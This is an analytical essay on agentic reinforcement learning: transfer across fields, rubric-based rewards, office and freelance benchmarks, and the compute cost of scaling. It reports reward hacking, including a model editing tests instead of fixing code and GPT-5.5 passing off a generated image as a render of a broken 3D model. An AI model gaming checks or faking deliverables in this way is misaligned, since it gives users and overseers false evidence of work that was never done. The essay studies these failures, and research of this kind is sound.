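Those 15 points include not only the effect of RL but also the effects of extra inference compute and any improvement in base models beyond the old trend. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro set a record of 144.6 in March 2025, although Kourabi and Patel estimate that little of its compute went to post-training. The 15 points could also understate RL's effect, because the non-reasoning models of the time had learned partly from reasoning models, as V3 did.

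The progress of those years is easier to attribute to RL as a whole than to agentic training in the strict sense. The steps from GPT-4o to o1 and from V3 to R1 came at least largely from training on reasoning. Training with tools became more important during 2025, and Composer 1.5 shows that scaling it up can improve a coding agent without changing the base model. But no public experiment shows that agentic training produced most of the general gain.

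In 2026, the leading developers also changed their base models, so fewer comparisons at the frontier isolate the effect of the training done on top of them. GPT-5.5, which has a retrained base, scored 158.7 on the index, 2.2 points above GPT-5.4, which was released seven weeks earlier. The existing trend would have produced a gain of 1.9 points over those seven weeks. The new base caused no obvious jump, but this doesn't mean it contributed little. OpenAI had spent many months improving the training built on the older base, and GPT-5.5 may have needed much of the new base's advantage just to match GPT-5.4.

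Some evidence for 2026 comes from open developers, and it is mixed. Most of the improvement in Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro on long programming tasks came before its RL stage, though the earlier training included agent trajectories. Cursor, however, kept improving its agent without changing the starting model. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Composer 2.5 also began from Kimi's open weights and ranked third on an index of coding agents from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Cursor again combined pretraining on code with RL in a matching harness.

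AI agents may also be speeding up AI research. According to the website Globaia, METR estimated in an assessment published on 5 November 2026 that the pace of progress at Anthropic had about doubled, but acknowledged that the public has to rely on METR's judgement more than would be ideal. If agents trained with RL help researchers find better pretraining data, RL will have contributed to the next base model before that model's own RL training begins. A developer could still measure the direct effects by applying its 2026 RL recipe to a 2025 base model and its 2025 recipe to a 2026 base model, but none has published such a test.

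## Do the gains extend to work that is hard to check?

Much paid work has no equivalent of a test suite. No simple program can check whether legal advice, a marketing plan or an animated advertisement is good, so developers can't train models on such work the way they train them to fix bugs. If agentic training also makes models better at this work, it could lead to general capability. If not, it produces skills that are valuable in software and mathematics but leave much other cognitive work out of reach.

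The gains could spread in three ways. Skills learned in code and mathematics might transfer to other fields. Developers might replace the test suite with written grading criteria that another model applies. Or they might build training environments for one occupation after another. Transfer matters most for unfamiliar tasks, because grading criteria and environments both require someone to anticipate the task.

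### Training on mathematics alone

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether training on mathematics transfers to other tasks in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* They trained two copies of the same base model, Qwen3-14B, only on mathematics. One learned by RL, with a reward for correct answers. The other learned by supervised fine-tuning on a larger model's worked solutions, after the researchers discarded those with wrong answers. They then evaluated both copies on three groups of four tests each.

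| Group of tests | Base model | After fine-tuning | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7% | 49.8% | 53.8% |
| Other reasoning (science, code, planning, medicine) | 30.2% | 45.3% | 51.0% |
| Tasks that need little reasoning, such as conversation | 45.7% | 21.1% | 53.2% |

(The paper prints 60.0% for RL on other reasoning, but its four scores average 51.0%.)

RL on mathematics improved the model's scores on all three groups of tasks, while fine-tuning more than halved its score on the tasks that need little reasoning. Among more than 20 existing reasoning models, those trained by RL also transferred better, though these models differ in many other ways.

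Two-thirds of RL's gain in other reasoning comes from a single planning test. The base model scored 10.7% on that test and both trained copies scored above 65%, so the base model's answers may not have been in a usable form. Without that test, RL raised the average from 36.6% to 46.2%, and fine-tuning barely changed it. The gain on medical questions, which probably depend more on knowledge than on reasoning, was under three points.

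Some of the remaining gain may come from choosing tokens better rather than from skills carried over from mathematics. In Karan and Du's experiment, lowering the base model's temperature improved its programming score nearly as much as RL on mathematics did.

Huan and colleagues also compared which words each kind of training made more likely. On mathematics problems, RL mainly affected words that structure an argument, such as "But" and "So", whereas fine-tuning affected many words unrelated to the task. A habit of objecting to one's own reasoning could help in almost any subject, which could explain the transfer. However, the fine-tuned copy learned from another model's writing and the RL copy from its own. This difference may explain why only the fine-tuned copy lost other abilities, so the comparison doesn't show that reward is better than imitation in general.

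*Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) found much less transfer. RL on mathematics generally helped with other mathematics tests but had limited benefits for code, science and logic. The largest models, with 14 billion parameters, got worse at one kind of logic puzzle as training went on. Both studies trained small models on one subject. More varied training may transfer better, as it did in DeepSeek's experiments with V3.2.

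### Turning a checklist into a reward

A doctor who reads a model's medical advice can usually list what a good answer should contain. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, turned such lists, called rubrics, into rewards for RL. A language model writes between seven and 20 criteria for each question, and a second model judges whether an answer meets each one. The reward is

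r = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ

Here cⱼ is 1 if the answer meets criterion j and 0 if it doesn't, and wⱼ is that criterion's weight. Essential criteria have a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3, and those for avoiding a known pitfall 0.9. With a single criterion that a program can check, the formula reduces to ordinary RLVR.

Suppose a question about chest pain has one criterion of each kind, and the essential one is to tell the patient to call an ambulance. An answer that leaves this out but meets the other three scores 1.9/2.9, or 66%. Fixed weights can therefore give a dangerous answer a fairly high reward. Gunjal and colleagues got better results overall by showing the judge the whole list of criteria and asking for one rating out of ten.

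Researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model with different rewards and tested it on 1,000 held-out questions from HealthBench, a medical benchmark with physician-written grading criteria.

| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on experts' answers | 20.4% |
| RL, with a judge that sees only the question and answer | 23.9% |
| RL, with a judge that also sees a reference answer | 31.7% |
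| RL, with criteria a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| RL, with criteria written by people | 34.8% |
| RL, with criteria a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

Specific criteria clearly helped. Generic ones, such as "response is concise", did worse because they missed what each question required. The best results also depended on human knowledge, either in the criteria or in a reference answer, so the method still needs someone who knows what a good answer looks like. Such people are easier to find for common medical questions than for original research.

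In the main experiments, GPT-4o mini judged the answers in both training and testing, so the models may partly have learned to write answers that it rates highly, whether or not they are better. This can't happen in the same way on GPQA's science questions, which are multiple-choice and have fixed correct answers. The method improved scores there too, but its relative advantage over training with an unguided judge was at most 7%, compared with 31% on HealthBench.

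Rubrics can also improve training on work that a program can check. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of the method, describes a study in which combining rewards from program checks and rubrics worked better than using either alone. Another study used rubrics to penalise faulty steps in mathematical solutions that ended with the right answer.

### When the judge can't do the job

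Older reward models tended to reward superficial features such as length and formatting. Rubrics reduce this problem by specifying what the judge should look for, but the judge must still be able to find it. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* shows how badly a judge can fail at this. The centre and Scale Labs run the Remote Labor Index, in which human evaluators decide whether an AI's work on a real freelance project is at least as good as a paid professional's. To save money, the centre built an automated judge that opens both pieces of work in the relevant applications, and calibrated it on older models.

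The judge accepted far more of the newer models' projects than people did. It accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.25%, so people had rejected at least 65% of the projects it accepted. For Claude Opus 4.8, the judge accepted 18.8% and people accepted 8.3%.

In one project, the client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 built a malformed 3D model, then used an image generator to make an attractive picture that wasn't based on it. The judge would have had to open and inspect the 3D file to notice, and today's models are still weak at operating such software. If this judge had supplied the reward in RL, training could have made fakes like this more common.

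The judge did rank the different models in nearly the right order. This is encouraging for RL, because GRPO only requires judging which attempts in a group are better than the others. But telling a weak model from a strong one is probably easier than ranking 16 attempts by the same model, and the judge could rank a convincing fake first.

### Building practice for each profession

Developers can buy environments that train models on specific tasks instead of waiting for transfer or a universal judge. Kourabi and Patel count more than 35 companies that sell RL environments. Some copy websites such as DoorDash for models to practise on. A copy often costs about $20,000, and OpenAI has reportedly bought hundreds. Others recreate workplace software such as Slack and Salesforce, then combine several programs into one task. A simulated colleague might message the model halfway through to ask for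 a change.

Doctors, lawyers and finance professionals design tasks for their own fields, write solutions and specify how to score attempts. Companies advertise that their models have improved at making spreadsheets and slide decks, and Kourabi and Patel attribute those improvements directly to additional RL. OpenAI doesn't publish a list of its environments, but it credits Astra's professional work partly to "targeted training for professional environments". A good score in accounting may therefore reflect practice in accounting, and outsiders usually can't tell how much of the skill transferred from other training.

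### Expense claims and visa forms

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), from XLANG Lab and its collaborators, tests agents on 108 computer tasks that take people a median of about 1.6 hours. To submit an expense claim in one task, the agent must read the right amount from messy receipts, find an employee number in an earlier report, respond to an email that arrives during the task and ask the user about an inconsistency. Opus 4.8 completed 20.6% of the tasks, the best result in June 2026. It had scored 83.5% on the original OSWorld, whose typical task takes two minutes.

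Most of this work can be checked automatically, although it resembles office work much more than programming does. Checks of files and application states supply about 88% of the total score, and models judge the rest. A lack of automatic checks therefore can't explain the low completion rate, although the work of building so many checks may explain why developers had trained less on such tasks. The agents could operate the software, but they failed because they forgot constraints, missed new information, guessed when they should have asked, and skipped verification. They spent less than 7% of their effort on finding and repairing their own mistakes.

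Full completion is also a strict standard. Each task has an average of 27 checkpoints, and an agent that passed each one 95% of the time, independently, would finish only a quarter of the tasks. The partial score gives credit for the checkpoints an agent does pass. Steel.dev, which tracks published results, lists these later scores:

| Model | Who ran the test | Partial score | Full completion |
|---|---|---|---|
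| Claude Opus 4.8 | The benchmark's authors | 54.8% | 20.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Snorkel AI, a co-author of the benchmark | 62.7% | 27.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Snorkel AI | 68.3% | 31.4% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | Meta | 66.9% | 32.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic, with modified tasks and grading | 77.9% | 41.7% |

The last row isn't comparable with the others. In Anthropic's launch table, as quoted by the software company Vellum, Opus 5 has a full-completion score of 39.6%, eight points above Snorkel's result for the same model. For Astra, OpenAI reports only a partial score, 72.6% on the tasks that work offline. Full completion has probably risen by about half since June, but the changes in tasks and settings make the exact gain uncertain.

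### Freelance projects and office documents

The Remote Labor Index contains 240 projects that freelancers had completed for clients on the site Upwork, such as a 3D model of a ring or a one-minute animated advertisement. The professionals reported spending 29 hours on each, on average. According to the Center for AI Safety, the best AI agent matched or beat the professional on 2.5% of projects when the index appeared, and Claude Fable 5 did so on 15.8% less than a year later. (The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives 16.1%.)

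Some of the improvement comes from the test conditions. Agents in the first evaluations had one hour per project, whereas the newer ones had up to 24 hours, better software and a second agent that criticised their work. Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project, compared with $50 for Opus 4.8, which scored 8.3%, though much of that difference is due to Fable 5's higher price per token.

GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional work, has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, and experts compare the AI's work with a human professional's. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says GPT 5 stacks up to humans* reports that GPT-4o won or tied in 13.7% of comparisons. By February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74%, according to Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*

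In the same month, the best score on the Remote Labor Index was about 4%. People grade the work in both benchmarks because no program can, so difficulty of checking doesn't explain the 70-point gap. GDPval's tasks mostly involve producing text and office files, and take people about seven hours. The Remote Labor Index's freelance projects usually take longer and require images, sound or 3D models. Language models are weaker at producing these, but they can evidently become good at some kinds of work that have no automatic check, especially when the product is a document.

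But these documents come from unusually well-specified assignments. Brand and Burnham point out that GDPval supplies all the information each task needs, and the model never has to ask a client what they want or learn how a company works. They expect even models with near-perfect scores to change jobs more than eliminate them, with people spending more time delegating and checking work.

The newest result was also a decline. Artificial Analysis (2026), which runs its own version of GDPval, rated Astra about 45 Elo points below its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. At that gap, Sol would be expected to win about 56% of head-to-head comparisons. Astra took 24 turns per task compared with Sol's 45, so its lower rating may come from doing less work per task rather than from a loss of ability. Still, Astra's large gains in mathematics did not automatically lead to better professional documents.

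### Six days to write a paper

Original research is harder to check than an office document because it has no reference answer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents ran on Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to run the model, and additional computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the two papers then graded the agents' results, acting as conference reviewers.

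The agents did all the engineering, though most of the researchers the team surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments. But the authors rejected both papers, giving one a 2 out of 6 and the other a 1.

One question was how to detect when a model that analyses tables receives data unlike its training data. The agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no internal signal would help. Viet Nguyen, an author of the original paper, called this conclusion "a huge leap". The other agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Neither agent used even half of its budget for running the model.

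Both agents could also ask AI reviewers for criticism, and the reviewers raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing their approach. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that reviewers like these could provide rewards for training models to do research, if they can recognise good work. The experiment can't show whether they recognise it, because both papers deserved rejection and a reviewer that rejected everything would also have been right.

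Two papers are a very small sample. The graders also knew that an AI had written them, and the graders had already answered the questions in their own way. A repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software produced nearly all the same failures, but the team hadn't yet tested newer models such as Opus 5.

These failures don't contradict OpenAI's results on open problems in mathematics. There, a mathematician gives the model a precise statement, and a proof of it is either correct or not. The agents in this experiment had to decide what evidence would answer a question and when to give up on an idea, and RL on problems with known answers gives a model little practice at either.

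### Narrow training or build order

One explanation for such uneven ability is that agentic RL makes a model strong only at the kinds of task it was trained on, while its performance on other tasks depends on the weaker general ability it got from pretraining. Another is that the pattern only reflects the order in which developers built training environments. They began with code and mathematics because work there was easiest to check, and other fields are behind because their environments came later.

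Both explanations fit a model that can repair software but can't design a ring, so they are easier to distinguish by what they predict.

| | If training is narrow | If build order explains the pattern |
|---|---|---|
| A field that gets many new environments | Scores rise on tasks like those in training, but models still fail when a job takes an unusual turn | The field catches up, including on ordinary tasks that the environments left out |
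| A field that gets none | Models improve only as fast as pretraining improves | The field lags, but gains something from skills it shares with others |
| The effort needed to add another field | About the same each time | Less each time, because many jobs require the same habits, such as keeping track of constraints |

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence against a strong version of the narrow explanation. Experienced workers made over 60,000 evaluations of AI performance on more than 6,000 tasks, and these showed broad, continuous improvement instead of sudden jumps in small groups of tasks. However, the study included only text-based tasks that language models could plausibly attempt, and better pretraining would also produce broad improvement.

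METR compared time horizons across fields and found similar growth rates but very different levels, as one would expect if most fields were following the same path with different starting dates. But a time horizon is only meaningful where longer tasks are harder, and the Center for AI Safety found that this isn't true of freelance work. Models failed at some quick jobs, such as transcribing music, and took only minutes to finish others that take people hours.

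OpenAI's own scores for Sol and Astra suggest that improvement can be uneven. From Sol to Astra, the score on AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, rose from 18.1% to 41.4%, while the score on medical questions for professionals rose only from 60.5% to 63.4%, and the score on OpenAI's design tasks from 47.4% to 50.0%. A large increase in general ability should have produced more even gains. But how easily work can be checked doesn't explain the pattern either, because Astra gained less than two points on DeepSWE's programming tasks, which are checkable.

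The build-order explanation, too, supports general capability only if gains transfer to unfamiliar tasks. To measure transfer in a frontier model, a developer would have to leave a whole profession out of the training environments, train on everything else, and compare the model's progress in that profession with its progress in the others.

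## Can agentic training keep scaling?

Developers can extend agentic training to new fields by building more environments, but each expansion also takes more compute. In October 2025, two months after GPT-5's release, Toby Ord argued in *How Well Does RL Scale?* that RL had produced large gains while it used little compute, and that it would soon need too much to expand much further. Models released since then allow a partial test of his prediction.

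### Two slopes on one chart

Ord starts from a chart that OpenAI published with o1. One panel plots AIME scores against RL compute and the other against inference compute, each on a logarithmic axis covering roughly a hundredfold increase. A later OpenAI chart, using another version of AIME, covers a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute, from early versions of o1 to the finished o3.

The slopes are easiest to compare as odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A rise in the success rate from 20% to 80% takes the odds from 0.25 to 4, a 16-fold increase.

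| What OpenAI increased | Increase in compute | AIME score | Effect of each tenfold increase on the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference, o1 | 100 times | about 20% → 80% | × 4 |
| RL, o1 | 100 times | about 33% → 66% | × 2 |
| RL, o1 to o3 | 10,000 times | about 26% → 88% | × 2.1 |

If each tenfold increase in RL compute doubles the odds of success, raising the success rate from 20% to 80% takes four such increases, or 10,000 times the compute. The same improvement takes only 100 times as much inference compute.

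Each whole-numbered GPT used about 100 times more pretraining compute than the last. Ord then estimates how much RL compute would match one of those steps, which he calls an educated guess. Two earlier estimates, one from Epoch AI, suggest that matching it with inference takes about 1,000 times more compute, or three tenfold increases. RL needs twice as many tenfold increases as inference, so it would take about 1,000,000 times more RL compute.

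Ord connects this inefficiency to the small amount of information in each reward. Another possible cause is that a model's attempts get longer during RL. If their length grows in proportion to the number of updates, total compute grows with the square of that number, so 100 times the compute allows only ten times as many updates.

### When RL stops being cheap

RL was a bargain at first because developers used so little of it. Counting pretraining as one unit of compute, a tenfold increase in RL has these effects:

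| RL before the increase | Total before | Total after | Growth in the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | 1.1 | 1.09 times |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 2 | 1.8 times |
| 1 | 2 | 11 | 5.5 times |
| 10 | 11 | 101 | 9.2 times |

Ord uses the first row to illustrate the step from o1 to o3. He estimates that by October 2025, developers had increased RL compute about a millionfold while at most doubling their total training compute. Another millionfold increase in RL compute would multiply the total by about 500,000, which Ord rounds up to a million. He calculates that multiplying Grok 4's total training compute by a million would mean replacing each of xAI's 200,000 GPUs with five data centres and using five years of the world's electricity.

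RL is more expensive than a count of its operations suggests. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* assumes that chips achieve 15% to 35% of their peak speed in pretraining but only 5% to 20% in RL. At the midpoints, an operation costs twice as much in RL. So when the two stages use equal compute, RL accounts for two-thirds of their combined cost, and using ten times as much RL compute multiplies that combined cost by seven.

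Epoch AI had forecast earlier in 2025 that if RL compute kept growing tenfold every few months, it would catch up with the largest total training budgets, perhaps within a year, and then grow only as fast as overall training compute, about four times a year. The available figures suggest that some developers have reached this point and others haven't. Even DeepSeek's RL share is uncertain. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan et al., 2025) puts RL for R1-Zero at 100,000 GPU-hours, or 3.75% of pretraining, while Epoch AI had estimated about 20% for R1.

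| Model | RL relative to pretraining | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning (Microsoft) | under 0.01% | Epoch AI's estimate |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra (Nvidia) | under 1% | Epoch AI's estimate from Nvidia's chip-hours |
| DeepSeek's R1-Zero and R1 | 3.75% and about 20% | The two estimates above |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro (Xiaomi) | nearly 20% of the cost | Xiaomi's RL spending and a rough pretraining estimate |
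| Grok 4 (xAI) | about 100% | Ord's reading of a chart at the model's launch |
| Composer 1.5 (Cursor) | over 100%, counting all post-training | Cursor's statement |

The first two models were trained on other reasoning models' output before RL, so they needed less RL. Ord thought in October 2025 that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were close to equality but had not reached it. The three companies have not published figures showing whether they have reached it since.

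At four times a year, a tenfold increase takes 20 months and a millionfold increase takes ten years. The tenfold increase from o1 to o3 took four months. Growth may slow further, because Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown only about 2.5 times a year since 2024. The leading laboratories can grow faster than chip sales for a while by taking a larger share of the world's chips, but Epoch AI expects the laboratories' growth to depend more directly on chip production within a few years.

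Developers also have some room within their own budgets. Epoch AI found that final training runs took a small share of research compute at OpenAI and two Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax. If the final run takes 10% of the budget, making it 5.5 times larger raises the budget by 45%, provided the experiments don't have to grow too. At least one more tenfold step would therefore be affordable, though no longer cheap.

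### How reliable is the 10,000-fold figure?

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies to Ord and recommends treating his figure with caution. OpenAI removed the numbers from the horizontal axes of the o1 chart, and each slope depends on only a few points.

The chart is also limited by AIME, where scores can't exceed 100%. o3 scores 88%, so its odds of solving a problem are about 7 to 1. Doubling those odds would raise its score to only 94%, so a model can keep improving at the same rate while its scores level off.

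Ord checks his estimate on other benchmarks and finds that o3 needs about three times as many tokens to match GPT-5 on SWE-bench and GPQA. His rule predicts this if GPT-5 had ten times as much RL as o3. But OpenAI hasn't disclosed how much RL GPT-5 had, so this comparison can't independently confirm the rule.

Composer 1.5 provides a different test of Ord's rule. Cursor scaled RL 20 times further on the same base model. If this means 20 times the compute, the rule predicts that the odds of success should rise about 2.5-fold. That would have raised Composer's score from 38% to 60% on CursorBench, from 57% to 76% on SWE-bench Multilingual, and from 40% to 62% on Terminal-Bench. The actual scores were 44%, 66% and 48%. Slopes can differ between benchmarks, and Cursor may not have used the most efficient methods, but this example gives no reason to think Ord was too pessimistic about agentic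 coding.

Better methods could still steepen the slope. Epoch AI points to a recipe from Khatri and colleagues that improves more than twice as steeply as GRPO in their experiments, though at much lower compute than o1 or o3. Doubling the slope in Ord's chart would reduce the increase in RL compute needed for the larger AIME gain from 10,000-fold to 100-fold, and for a GPT-sized step from a million-fold to 1,000-fold. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI had little reason to optimise RL while it was such a small part of the cost, and that better and more varied tasks have probably helped since.

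The exchange rate between RL and inference also doesn't apply to every task. According to Epoch AI, RL has enabled models to do many of METR's tasks that they previously couldn't do with any amount of inference compute.

Epoch AI accepts that these harder tasks usually take long outputs, but expects the expense to be temporary. Reaching about 27% on FrontierMath took 43 million output tokens with o4-mini in April 2025 and five million with GPT-5.2 in December. GPT-5.2's tokens cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold. At that rate, the cost would fall fivefold over a full year, which is the low end of Epoch AI's rough estimate of five to ten times. These savings don't necessarily make it cheaper to train the newest model with RL, because the developer has to generate attempts with that model rather than with a smaller one that performs as well as the previous model.

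### The models after GPT-5

Ord thought another tenfold increase in RL might bring one more jump in reasoning, but after that he expected "the end of the line for cheap RL-scaling". Progress did not slow over the following year. On Epoch AI's capabilities index, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 166 in September 2026, a slightly faster rise than the trend of about 14 points a year.

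This doesn't refute Ord's claim about cost, because developers didn't rely on RL alone. OpenAI retrained its base model for GPT-5.5 and called Astra the product of its largest training run. Meta significantly increased training compute on coding tasks but also used more varied environments, according to a statement quoted in Willison's *Introducing Muse Code and Muse Spark 1.2* (2026). For Composer 2.5, Cursor kept the same base as Composer 2 and made its environments more complex. Cursor has since begun training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times more total compute. We would expect these decisions if adding RL to an old base had become less worthwhile, although the companies may also have been waiting for larger data centres.

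Ord's broader conclusion has held up less well. He believed that pretraining had stalled and RL was near its limit, so longer reasoning was the only way left to gain from more compute. The return to larger base models weakens that conclusion, and newer models don't always need more tokens to improve. OpenAI says GPT-5.5 outperformed GPT-5.4 on agentic tests while using fewer tokens. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) describes RL with a penalty on thinking time. The model first improved by reasoning for longer, then learned to solve problems with far fewer tokens, and later improved further by lengthening its solutions again.

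### A curve with a ceiling

Even with unlimited money, RL on one model and one set of tasks may stop improving. Khatri and colleagues studied this in experiments that took more than 400,000 GPU-hours, mostly with an 8-billion-parameter model and mathematics problems. They measured how often the model solved 1,000 problems that they had held out of training, and fitted an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)ᴮ)

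R is the success rate after C units of RL compute, and R₀ is the rate at the start. A is the ceiling the curve approaches as compute grows. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B determines how steeply it improves around that point. In the largest run, B was 1.7. With that value, a model makes 76% of its possible gain by twice C_mid and 98% by ten times C_mid, so further compute can add at most the remaining 2%.

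Developers can therefore improve RL either by raising the ceiling or by reaching it sooner.

| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| A different loss function | Higher ceiling than a common GRPO variant |
| More precise arithmetic in the last layer | Ceiling rose from 0.52 to 0.61 |
| Larger batches of problems | Slower at first, higher ceiling |
| Attempts of up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 | Slower at first, higher ceiling |
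| A larger model | Much higher ceiling, and it passed the small model with a sixth of the RL compute |
| Continuing to generate attempts while the weights change | Nearly the same ceiling, reached sooner |
| A different way of scaling the advantages | Little effect |

The arithmetic matters because one program generates the attempts and another updates the weights. Small rounding differences make the two programs compute different probabilities for the same token, and the training formula uses the ratio of those probabilities.

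The effect of each choice also depends on the rest of the recipe. Khatri and colleagues combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL, then reversed them one at a time. Most of these versions needed more compute to reach a similar ceiling. Even the precision fix, which had made a large difference on its own, barely mattered for the small model in the full recipe, though it still helped the larger one.

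Small runs predicted larger ones well. Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a 100,000-hour run and predicted a ceiling of 0.645. The model levelled off near 0.65, and three repeated runs of ScaleRL suggested an error margin of about 0.02. A power law fitted to the same early data predicted a ceiling of 1.0, so the choice of formula was important. This test predicted the result of only doubling the compute, and another, with the larger model, predicted the result of almost tripling it. Neither shows that the curve can predict the result of a tenfold increase.

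In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that even a short extrapolation can go wrong. They trained two copies of a 14-billion-parameter model, one on mathematics and one on mathematics and code, and fitted both an S-curve and a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Over the first 200 steps, the two fits were often nearly indistinguishable. When training continued to 350 steps, almost doubling the compute, the copy trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while the other levelled off as the S-curve predicted. Predictions worked well for mathematics tests but were less reliable for coding and planning.

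A straight stretch of a scaling curve therefore can't show how far away the ceiling is. That applies to OpenAI's charts and to Meta's report that Muse Spark's success on its training tasks rose linearly with the logarithm of the number of RL steps. Meta also found steady improvement on tasks the model hadn't trained on, which is better evidence of useful progress. But Meta measured training in steps, and if the attempts grew longer, each step took more compute than the last.

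The ceiling in the formula applies to a fixed model and a fixed set of training tasks, so developers can raise it by changing either. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) finds that a model's pretraining loss strongly predicts how well it performs after RL, and that the relationship becomes more consistent as RL compute increases. This suggests that a better base model raises what RL can achieve, so scaling pretraining and scaling RL complement each other. However, Khatri and colleagues left agentic training for future work, and it may follow a different curve.

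### Tasks that wear out

More compute helps only if the model has suitable tasks to practise on. Patel and Kourabi's *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* (2025), an earlier SemiAnalysis report, describes how Alibaba used fewer than 4,000 question-and-answer pairs in one stage of RL for its Qwen3 model. Each question had to be new to the model and as hard as possible while remaining within its reach, and together they had to cover many subjects. Finding such a set takes a lot of filtering and repeated trials with the model.

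The supply of useful tasks also shrinks as a model improves, because it learns nothing from a task it always solves. ScaleRL permanently removes any problem the model has solved at least 90% of the time. Developers therefore need harder tasks for each better model, and fewer people are qualified to write them.

Agentic tasks need working environments too. To teach a model to use a bank's website, developers have to build a copy that responds to almost any action the model might take, according to the newsletter Big Technology. Thousands of copies must run at once without crashing, respond fast enough to keep expensive chips busy, and prevent the model from escaping or overloading the machine. On real websites, the model also runs into tests designed to block automated visitors.

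AI agents can do some of this work. DeepSeek, for example, used one to build its synthetic environments. If better models also build better environments, the supply could grow along with the demand. But an agent can't easily speed up feedback from the physical world. Patel and Kourabi note that biological experiments and industrial processes can only run so fast, so a model that learns from their results would have to wait for them.

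### Long attempts and few rewards

Longer tasks need more machine time per reward, because an agent that takes ten times as many steps may still get only one score at the end. A single machine can complete 144 ten-minute attempts in a day, but only two or three ten-hour ones.

The length of the tasks that the best models can handle grows more than sixfold a year, at the rate METR measured from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run agents grew by a factor of 4.6 in the past year, and its raw computing capacity by a factor of 2.6. If developers train on the longest tasks these models can handle, and the compute needed for each attempt rises in proportion to the task's length, a developer whose capacity grows at either rate can run fewer attempts each year. The compute needed may rise more slowly, because agents often work much faster than people. Developers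 can also reward intermediate results or train on shorter parts of a task, but then someone has to decide what counts as progress before the task is finished.

### When more training finds the loophole

RL makes high-scoring behaviour more likely, whether or not the developer wanted it. Patel and Kourabi describe a robot arm that was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one. The reward measured the height of the red block's bottom face, so the arm turned the block upside down instead of stacking it. They also report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes edited tests instead of fixing the code being tested.

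Scaling makes rare loopholes easier to find. If a model finds a loophole in one of every 100,000 attempts on average, a small experiment will probably miss it. At Xiaomi's rate of 25,000 attempts per step, the chance of finding it within ten steps is 92%. The danger is greatest on tasks the model can't solve legitimately. If one attempt in a group of 16 exploits the loophole and the other 15 fail, GRPO gives the exploit an advantage of +3.9, the largest possible in a group of that size.

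A reward that checks only the final answer can also be wrong in a less obvious way, because a model can earn full credit with faulty reasoning. Patel and Kourabi suspect this is one reason o3 often made things up, but they offer no experiment to confirm it.

Developers can reduce these problems. According to Patel and Kourabi, Anthropic significantly reduced such behaviour in Claude 4 by improving its environments, clarifying the reward signals and monitoring the training. This work has to continue as models improve, because a stronger model may find loopholes in the checks that a weaker one couldn't find. If the checks don't improve as fast as the model, more RL can raise the training score while making the model worse at the real task.
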